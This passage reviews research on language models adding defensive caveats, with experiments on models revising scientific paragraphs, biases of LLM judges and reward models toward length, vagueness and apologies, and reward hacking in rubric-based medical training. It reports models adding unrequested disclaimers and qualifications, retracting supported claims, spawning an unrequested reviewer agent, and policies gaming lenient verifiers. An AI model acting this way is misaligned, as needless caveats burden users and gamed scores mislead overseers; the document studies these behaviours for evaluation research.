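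A smaller experiment with business drafts suggests that models add defensive statements even when nobody mentions a reviewer. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol to expand 25 short drafts into "rigorous" reports for a supervisor. The model added 59 defensive statements, more than two per report, though this total is rough because another language model counted them and no person checked the count. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The model added that delivering the technology would not by itself show that the project had met its objectives, which the supervisor could already tell from the target. Chang also saw a writing agent set up a second agent as a reviewer, though nobody had asked for a review, and then answer its objections in the report.

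In published machine-learning abstracts, by contrast, hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became less common after language models came into use. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of scientific papers for testing summaries, reports that their frequency fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This does not contradict the experiments, because many authors may ask models only for polishing, and the abstracts predate GPT-6 Astra. A count of single words would also miss a sentence such as "these results do not establish a cause". Still, the decline is a reason not to assume that papers in general have become more defensive.

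### When the model reviews its own text

Liao and colleagues also had each of four models act as reviewer and then author. The model listed a paragraph's weaknesses, revised the paragraph to address them, and repeated the process twice. The researchers told it that it could not run experiments or add results.

After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 11 per cent of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 25 per cent. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost never retracted a claim in a single rewrite. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications, at 0.54 per 100 words, but retracted only 1.2 per cent of the claims. By the third round the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. When the models only polished the text for three rounds, the rate of qualifications stayed at its original level.

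Some increase was inevitable, because an author who cannot run an experiment that a reviewer requests has few options other than to qualify the claim, delete it or argue back. All of the models worked under the same restriction, so the difference between the GPT models and Claude is more informative.

By the third round, 30 per cent of the claims had disappeared from GPT-6 Astra's text, and a missing claim cannot count as retracted. The fall in its retraction rate to 17 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it had restored the authors' confidence. The researchers read 12 of the claims the models had dropped and judged about a third of the deletions to be defensive. About half had disappeared when a model rewrote the paragraph as definitions and statements of scope.

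### Was the caution warranted?

In rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, most of the added qualifications were redundant, but most of the retractions were warranted. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged both independently, without knowing which model or prompt had produced the text.

The students judged 60 ungrounded qualifications: 36 from GPT-6 Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students called 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong, and they disagreed on the other five. A "redundant" sentence was not wrong but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited or hedged the claim. Such sentences come close to the definition of a performative caveat, since a reader who learns nothing from a sentence has no reason to act on it. But more than a quarter of the sample was warranted, so deleting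 every ungrounded qualification would remove useful warnings.

The 60 per cent share may not apply to all the added qualifications. Vague limits on scope made up 10 of the 36 GPT-6 Astra sentences in the sample, about twice their share of the qualifications the model added under the ordinary peer-review request. If these limits are redundant more often than other kinds of qualification, the sample overstates how common redundancy is.

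The students judged the 46 claims that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had marked as retracted in GPT-6 Astra's rewrites, mixed with 12 that it had marked as kept or softened. Both students saw a retraction in only 18 cases. They agreed that 13 of these retractions were warranted and one was unnecessary. Eight of the 18 claims were contradicted by the paper's results or supported only in a weaker form, and another eight were explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted. None of the 18 was found supported by both students.

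One warranted retraction concerned ALTI, a method for identifying the words that most influence a language model's output. The paper had said that ALTI's better results on short sentences were to be expected because simpler texts are easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparison did not establish this. Both students agreed with the model because the paper never separates the effect of sentence length from other differences between its datasets. The correction could change a reader's conclusion about when the method works.

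Both students also found four claims that the papers supported but GPT-6 Astra had changed unnecessarily. One paper used readability scores to show that lay summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify the science more than those from another source. GPT-6 Astra replaced this finding with a remark that the summaries' length and authorship did not show how much they simplify, although the readability scores did.

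A language model was a poor substitute for these readers. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge all 482 claims against the evidence sheets, and two other PhD students checked 40 of its verdicts. Both students agreed with it on 9 of the 12 claims it called supported, but on none of the 12 it called overstated or contradicted. The same model had found planted qualifications almost perfectly, so recognising a caveat is evidently much easier than judging whether the claim needed one.

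### AI reviewers and human readers

AI reviewers preferred the more defensive versions. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored rewritten paragraphs from 1 to 10, assuming their numbers were correct. Rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored higher overall than polished ones, by 1.22 points when GPT-6 Astra wrote them and by 0.69 when Claude Opus 5.5 did. Soundness scores for GPT-6 Astra's rewrites rose by 1.84 points.

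A higher score for soundness is partly deserved. The instructions defined soundness as how well a paragraph's claims match its evidence, so a reviewer should reward an author who narrows an excessive claim. To isolate the effect of the qualifications, the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete them and change almost nothing else. Across 144 pairs of paragraphs, the overall score fell by 0.82 points and soundness by 1.12. The reviewers complained that the trimmed versions made claims that were too broad or did not discuss limitations.

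The trimming also shortened the paragraphs, typically by about a fifth. The overall score fell by 0.41 in the third of pairs that lost the fewest words and by 1.24 in the third that lost the most. This could mean that reviewers reward each qualification, or that they reward length and content of any kind. Deleting an equal amount of other text from the same paragraphs would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The editor also removed every flagged qualification it could, including any that were warranted, so the 0.82 does not measure the reward for redundant ones alone.

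Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Style over Substance?* that six models acting as reviewers gave papers higher scores when the wording was confident than when it was hedged.

Human readers found the defensive text harder to read. Four senior PhD students in computer science read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, half of them polished and half rewritten with a reviewer's concerns in mind. They never saw both versions of the same paragraph. On a seven-point scale, average ease of reading fell from 5.75 for the polished versions to 5.05 for the defensive ones, and reading effort rose from 2.55 to 3.60. Ratings of how certain the authors seemed fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5. The AI reviewers, by contrast, had rated GPT-6 Astra's defensive rewrites as clearer than its polished ones.

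The readers still answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, although the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Readers should be less certain of an overstated claim, so the loss of apparent certainty is not always a fault. The four readers never saw the trimmed versions, so other changes in the rewrites could account for some of the extra effort. With so few readers, the results may not hold for readers in general.

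The mismatch matters if developers use AI reviewers to select revisions or train models to revise. Liao and colleagues warn against doing this without checking the qualifications against the evidence. They saw only what the models wrote, so they do not know what in the models' training produced the behaviour. Experiments that follow a model through training could better show whether rewards cause it.

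OpenAI appears to have noticed similar habits. *Using GPT-6*, its guide for developers, suggests telling the model not to add unsolicited disclaimers about hypothetical risks, and to avoid vague qualifiers and contrasts with alternatives the user never raised. The guide presents these suggestions as responses to behaviour seen in GPT-6 Astra, but does not report how often it occurred. The line about disclaimers comes from advice on stopping the model from pausing too often for approval, so it only indirectly supports the findings on scientific writing.

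GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Liao and colleagues had finished generating their texts about six weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes the new model as more concise and direct by default. It could therefore add fewer redundant qualifications, but a concise model can still retract an author's claim in a single sentence.

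## Do LLM judges prefer longer, vaguer or more hedged answers?

LLM judges differ on whether they prefer longer answers, often prefer vague answers to specific ones, and usually mark an answer down for expressing doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Most of them also rate a response as safer when it begins with an apology. Judges respond differently to each of these properties, even though all of them can be called hedging. A performative caveat adds length and is often vague, but it need not express any doubt about the recommendation.

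Some of the experiments test LLM judges and others test *reward models*. A reward model gives each answer a single number for quality, which developers use to train other models. It learns from pairs of answers with a label for the better one, usually on the assumption that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where *r* is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A feature that raises *r* without improving the answer is a bias.

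*BiasReducer* (2026), which describes a way to correct reward models, treats length, verbosity (needless detail or repetition) and hedging as separate biases. Correcting only one can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing length during training shortened a model's answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate.

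### Length

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's preference for longer answers that are no better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They used 23 answers that contained numbered lists, all responding to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers put the new list in front of the old one, so every point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three called a tie when the answers were identical, so the rephrasing was enough to mislead them.

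Later judges are more varied. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs consisting of an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The expansions added elaboration but no new facts, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{prefers the longer answer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter answer})$$

and runs from −1 to 1. A judge that chose the longer answer in 30 pairs and the shorter one in 8, and called the other 12 ties, would score +0.44.

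| Judge | Bias score | Net pairs won by the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the padded answers, and GPT-4o was neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers by a net difference of only six pairs, so its preference is less certain than those of Llama and the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded answers, which might explain the Gemini judges' preference, but Llama had the strongest preference for them.

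Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 per cent of their length. Every judge preferred the full version in at least 88 per cent of these pairs. All five judges can therefore detect missing content, and they differ mainly in how they treat filler.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a larger comparison, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no verbosity bias, with no judge above 0.010. It used one judging prompt and a different measure of length bias, so its figures are not directly comparable with Soumik's. It also warns against applying its figures to other tasks.

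The two results may be compatible if padding sways a judge mainly when the answers are otherwise similar. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found such a contrast when 11 judges assessed the safety of responses. When a judge compared a response with a longer paraphrase of it, the paraphrase's net win rate (wins minus losses) ranged from −25 to +8 per cent. Lengthening the responses of one of two competing models changed that model's win rate by less than 2.5 percentage points with every judge. Near-equal answers are common in reinforcement learning, where the judge compares several attempts by the same policy at the same prompt, so a bias that looks negligible when comparing different models could still matter there.

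Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and with a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models became less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

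A judge that seems to prefer answers listing risks and alternatives may be responding to the formatting rather than the content, because models often present these lists as bullet points. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while the four judges with strong preferences chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

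### Vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call an answer vague if it makes broad statements about many aspects of a question without giving the concrete information requested. They measured the effect of vagueness using *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an answer that should differ in only one feature.

GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to sound comprehensive by touching briefly on more topics. It then rewrote that vague version at about the same length, making it concrete again by covering the most relevant topic in depth. The judges compared the two rewrites, because comparing the vague version with the original answer would have mixed the effect of vagueness with the effect of rewriting.

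The researchers made 100 such pairs, from questions about research on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the judge or reward model prefers the vague answer in pair *i*, and 0 if it does not. Let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of three human annotators. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

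Skew is how often the model prefers the vague version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people.

One question was how NLP researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer described training neural networks on dialogues that contain ambiguities, and the move to models such as BERT and GPT. The vague answer had headings for objectives, data, technology, evaluation, applications, challenges and future directions, with general remarks under each, such as "a spectrum of methodologies". People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher, so $m_i = 1$ and $h_i = 0$. The pair therefore counts toward both skew and miscalibration. If people had also preferred the vague answer, it would have counted only toward skew.

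On average, four reward models preferred the vaguer answer about 61 per cent of the time (skew). They disagreed with people more than half the time (miscalibration), so on these questions they were no better a guide to human preferences than a coin toss. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also preferred vague answers more often than people did.

This result has limits. The questions needed expertise, so the researchers did the annotation themselves. All three knew what the study was about, though they agreed well with one another. The questions also called for technical detail, so a vague answer clearly failed, which may be less true when someone asks for general advice. Layout may also have contributed to the result. In the example, the vague answer had headings and the specific one was continuous prose, and the same reward models preferred structured answers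 in 89.5 per cent of a separate set of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the structured answer in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4 per cent of the pairs where only one contained jargon. A reward model could learn from such tendencies to favour these features in general. Averaged over the five features studied, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's choices on the same test pairs.

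This explanation is weaker for vagueness. The correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the test pairs, where people liked vague answers much less than the reward models did. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people who label training data penalize broad statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. This is plausible, and it would also apply to a caveat such as "market conditions may change".

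The researchers did show that training can reduce the bias. They used *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds training examples that isolate the unwanted feature. They took pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and trained the reward model to prefer the other one. Training on 1,000 such examples reduced skew by about 30 percentage points and miscalibration by about 23 (95 per cent confidence interval, 9 to 36). Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

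In these examples, the vague answer is always the rejected one. A reward model could therefore learn to penalize any broad answer, including one that rightly covers several risks, and a general benchmark might not reveal the problem. When the researchers applied the method to structured answers, which people liked about as much as the reward models did, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent. An increase of that size could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with overcorrection.

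### Uncertainty markers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test whether judges can ignore *uncertainty markers*, phrases that tell the reader how sure the writer is. GPT-4o inserted these markers into existing answers, drawing on 20 common phrases that express doubt and 20 that express confidence, and people checked the edits. The markers left the facts unchanged, so they should not have affected the judges' verdicts.

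EMBER has two tasks. In the first, the judge uses a reference answer to decide whether each of 2,000 answers to factual questions is correct. In the second, it picks the correct one of two outputs for each of 823 instructions. The table shows how often each judge was right. For the first task, it covers only GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | Accepts a correct answer: plain | Accepts a correct answer: hedged | Picks the correct output: both plain | Picks the correct output: only the correct one hedged |
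|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-4o rejected 7 per cent of the correct answers when they were plain and 26 per cent when they were hedged. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception in the first task, but in the second it also did worse when only the correct output was hedged. Phrases such as "very confidently" also lowered most judges' accuracy, but by less than hedges did. Most of these judges preferred a plain statement to one that expressed either doubt or confidence.

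Confident or hedged wording barely affected human graders. On 100 of the factual questions, their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for both plain and confident answers and 87.0 per cent for hedged ones.

The penalty was large enough to make one judge favour the weaker model. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won only 22.8 per cent of the time.

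Some of these phrases would bother a human reader too. An answer that opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gives one is less useful than a plain statement to someone who has to act on it. But the judges had to decide whether the answer was correct, and the researchers had added the doubt whether or not there was a reason for it.

Later studies found the same penalty in other settings. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers from four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

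$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

A hedged wrong answer is better than a direct wrong answer because it signals doubt to the reader, but all five reward models preferred the direct one. Their accuracy in choosing the correct answer fell by 22.6 per cent on average when it was the hedged one.

The researchers reduced this bias without retraining the models. They averaged each reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. Hedged answers then generally did better, but a model still scored direct answers higher where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and scored hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The corrected scores therefore depended partly on whether the model could rank the plain answers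 correctly, as they should if hedging is to be useful.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that LLM evaluators in simulated job interviews scored hedged answers 2.610 on average and confident ones 3.276. Every model tested scored the hedged answers lower. This fits the finding that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores when the wording was confident.

The judging prompt affects how strongly a judge favours assertive answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved towards it. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline prompt, at most 2 with one alternative and 8 to 14 with another. If a judge penalises doubt, changing its prompt may therefore fix much of the problem.

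LLM judges used to detect hedging also sometimes change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026) asked nine models whether answers to political questions were hedged. The models changed 54 per cent of their yes/no verdicts when pushback cited an invented consensus against them. Verdicts are much more stable in ordinary use. Across all the judging tasks in the study, repeating a question or making a trivial change to it altered only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts.

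### Apologies in safety evaluation

Developers also use LLM judges to decide which of two responses is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether wording alone could influence that decision, using 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They added a fixed sentence to the start of responses, apologising for being unable to respond, and left the rest unchanged. An edited response could therefore contain both the apology and an answer.

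Judges compared each response with an apologetic copy of it, and the correct verdict was a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy, by a net 39 to 97 per cent, with GPT-4 Turbo the most susceptible. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R favoured the original by 49 per cent.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the researchers added the apology to all responses from one of two competing models. That model's win rate rose by 10 to 15 percentage points with five judges and by 1 to 6 points with another five, but fell by 8 points when Command R was the judge. A difference of even a few points can change which of two similar models looks safer.

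Models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so an apology usually signals a safe response. The researchers suggest that judges rely on this association instead of checking the rest of the response. Other signs of responsibility did not have the same effect. About half the judges marked down a response with an invented source, and few reacted much to a closing offer of further help. Judges that agreed more with human annotators were not reliably more resistant to such wording. Combining several judges' verdicts reduced its effect but did not remove it.

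A judge that scores refusals higher when they include "I'm sorry" may also score advice higher when it includes "I am an AI, not a doctor", since both phrases sound responsible. This experiment did not test the second phrase.

### Why might judges penalise doubt but reward caveats?

The results are consistent with each other if the effect of a qualification depends on what it qualifies. "I'm not sure, but sign contract A" weakens the recommendation. "Sign contract A. Any contract carries some legal risk, and demand could weaken" keeps the recommendation firm and adds material that a judge can count as thoroughness. The same judge could therefore penalise the first answer and reward the second.

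The judge's instructions also matter. EMBER's judges assessed whether an answer was correct, and adding caution to a correct answer does not improve its correctness. A judge that assesses completeness or soundness has more reason to give credit for stated limitations. AI reviewers gave scientific paragraphs lower scores after an editor removed qualifications, but the cuts also shortened the paragraphs, which may have affected the scores.

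There is less evidence about hedging words scattered through longer advice. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) compared a reward model's scores for sound and harmful advice on subjects such as health, money and law. The difference in the number of hedging words between two answers correlated at only 0.07 with the difference in their scores. They used two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, so a model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" may give nearly the same score however often an answer uses "may" or "could". However, the model scored sound advice much higher than harmful advice, which could have hidden a modest effect of wording.

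A preference for hedging words can also arise as a side effect of training. Puri and Prakash trained the reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer won. The correlation between the model's scores and hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The politer answers contained 37 per cent more hedging words, which the training was not meant to reward. They were also 29 per cent longer, so the experiment does not show which feature the model learned to favour.

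The claim that judges reward performative caveats in practical advice is still an inference, because the experiments tested vague answers about research topics, expressions of doubt mostly attached to short factual answers, and apologies before responses to potentially harmful requests. A direct test could give judges four answers to the workshop owner's question: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with "I'm not sure" in front, the recommendation followed by the idle risks about rent and demand, and the recommendation followed by an equally long passage about the broken saw and the late payment. If judges scored the last two equally, and both above the recommendation alone, they would be rewarding caveats whether or not they were useful. If only the answer about the saw and the payment scored higher than the recommendation alone, they would be rewarding how much it helps the owner.

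## Does training on rubrics teach models to add disclaimers and lists?

Training on medical rubrics can teach a model to add disclaimers, referrals and lists. In the most detailed experiment so far, a model's answers met 25.6 per cent of the disclaimer criteria before training and 60.4 per cent after it, and they nearly tripled in length. LLM judges that rated the answers without seeing the rubrics found them no safer than before, and worse overall.

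Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while moving away from the quality the reward was meant to measure. This can happen because the verifier credits an answer for criteria it does not meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters, even if the verifier judges every criterion correctly. The researchers measured the two problems separately.

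### How the experiment worked

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had a rubric from RubricHub, a public collection with criteria written by language models. The model was given only the prompt, and a verifier graded sixteen of its answers each time.

For each subject, the researchers did one training run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. They evaluated the results with a panel of three frontier models that played no part in the training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 per cent of the criteria. The weak verifier agreed on about 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and when it disagreed it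 was usually too generous. In science it wrongly accepted 20 per cent of the criteria and wrongly rejected only 4 per cent.

### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

To find out how much of the policy's progress was real, the researchers checked it every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the verifier credited at one check but had not credited at the check before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

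$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

*w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40 per cent.

With the weak verifier, the share of new credit that went to criteria no panel member thought the answer had met rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, also started near 39 per cent in medicine and rose by about 25 points. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

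The rise could occur without the policy getting better at exploiting the verifier, because random changes in the verifier's verdicts make up a larger share of what is new once real progress slows. The scores are firmer evidence. In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36, while the verifier's score kept rising until near the end. The policy improved at first, but the weak verifier did not detect that the improvement had stopped.

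The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain what went wrong in each of the 53,447 incorrect credits across the four runs, and sorted the explanations into six types.

| Type of failure | What the verifier accepted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | One of two things that the criterion required together | 32.9% |
| Topical alignment | Anything on the same broad topic | 21.1% |
| Inferred content | A claim that the answer never stated | 17.9% |
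| Missing supporting element | A claim without the required reason or qualifier | 16.6% |
| Concept substitution | A related but different concept | about 8% |
| Incomplete enumeration | A list with too few items | about 3% |

Short lists were the rarest problem. The more common errors matter more for caveats, because a vague warning is nearly always on topic and rarely includes a reason. If a criterion for the workshop owner's answer required the model to explain how a supplier failure would change the choice, a verifier making these errors could give credit for "The supplier could fail". The strong verifier gave incorrect credit about one seventh as many times as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

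In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether general remarks can earn credit when the required content is missing. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier still gives it credit.

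They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training, and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion while keeping the general remarks. The verifier GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of the cases where it had originally done so, and a second verifier, GPT-5.4-mini, did so in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent respectively. Assuming that GPT-5.5 deleted everything it should have, the required content made surprisingly little difference to the verdict. Wrongly given credit can affect what the policy learns, because the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. Fan and Yoon found that removing one wrong credit could make the training discourage an answer it had previously encouraged.

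### What the criteria reward

A better verifier cannot help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. An answer meets a *presence-based criterion* by containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease, and an *absence-based criterion* by avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail. The table shows how much weight each kind carried, and how often the policy's answers met it before and after training with the strong verifier.

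| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |
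| Something to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Scores on disclaimer criteria rose by 34.9 points, more than for any other kind. These criteria carried 8.4 per cent of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain in score (0.084 × 34.9 = 2.9 of 13.5 points). The category also covers referrals, since the researchers' example is a criterion for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. Scores on criteria for listing items and mentioning topics also rose by more than the average.

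Disclaimers probably improved the most because they are the easiest content to predict. The policy never sees the rubric, so it has to learn what rubrics usually contain. "Consult your doctor" can meet a criterion on thousands of medical prompts, whereas a statement about plasma volume in pregnancy fits very few and requires medical knowledge. In a separate test that supports this explanation, putting the rubric in the untrained policy's instructions raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75. The policy could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, but it did not reliably include that content without seeing the rubric.

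The imbalance between the two kinds of criteria is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer contains but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

These figures do not show how many of the new disclaimers were performative. They cover only prompts whose rubrics called for a disclaimer, and some of those prompts surely warranted one. They also do not show how often the trained model added disclaimers where no criterion rewarded them.

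### Were the answers better?

The three panel models also compared the trained and untrained policies' answers without seeing the rubrics. In this *rubric-free judging*, they rated five qualities and the answer overall from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
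| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The safety result is the most informative, because the judges were told to give the top safety rating only to answers with "appropriate caveats" and to give lower ratings when important caveats were missing. The trained model met far more of the disclaimer criteria, but its safety rating fell by 0.15. That change may be too small to mean anything, and the additional factual errors may also have cancelled out some benefit from the disclaimers.

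The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when judging without them. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

The average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), but there was no such link for absence-based criteria. Longer answers contained more false claims, but meeting presence-based criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims. The trained model may therefore have made more errors largely because it made more claims.

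Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, still fell with the stronger verifier, but by less. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 with the weak verifier. In science it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65.

However, the rubric-free judges' instructions somewhat favoured the untrained model's short answers. The judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a defensible standard for medical advice.

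The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The researchers gave its questions to the model they had already trained on RubricHub. Among the prompts with a clear winner under both methods, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68 per cent, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent. The trained model met 56.2 per cent of the disclaimer criteria, up from 45.4 per cent before training, and the gain on criteria for lists of items was about the same. The overall quality score fell by only 0.24, and the safety score rose by 0.03.

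Rubric-free ratings fell less on HealthBench, probably because its answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are also more balanced, with 22.5 per cent of the weight on absence-based criteria. That cannot explain the smaller fall, because the judges giving these ratings never saw the rubrics and the policy had not trained on them.

### Do other experiments agree?

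Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also reported the changes in disclaimers and quality only for the 7-billion-parameter policy, which is far smaller than the models most people use.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on the same medical data with a different verifier and found an even larger effect. Answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model only 3.1 per cent of the time when given Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions. The safety rating fell from 5.46 to 4.98.

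In one of their examples, a user who had coughed all winter, recovered and started coughing again asked whether allergies could be the cause and whether there was a medicine for it. The trained model answered and signed off with "Stay well!". It then added seven warning signs of a severe allergic reaction, wrote a second answer, signed off again and began a third. It advised the user three times, in nearly the same words, to see a healthcare provider if the cough persisted or came with fever, shortness of breath or wheezing. The first instance of this advice is decision-relevant, although it doesn't say how long a cough must last to count as persistent, which this user needed to know. The other two are performative because they repeat the first. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it may not be typical.

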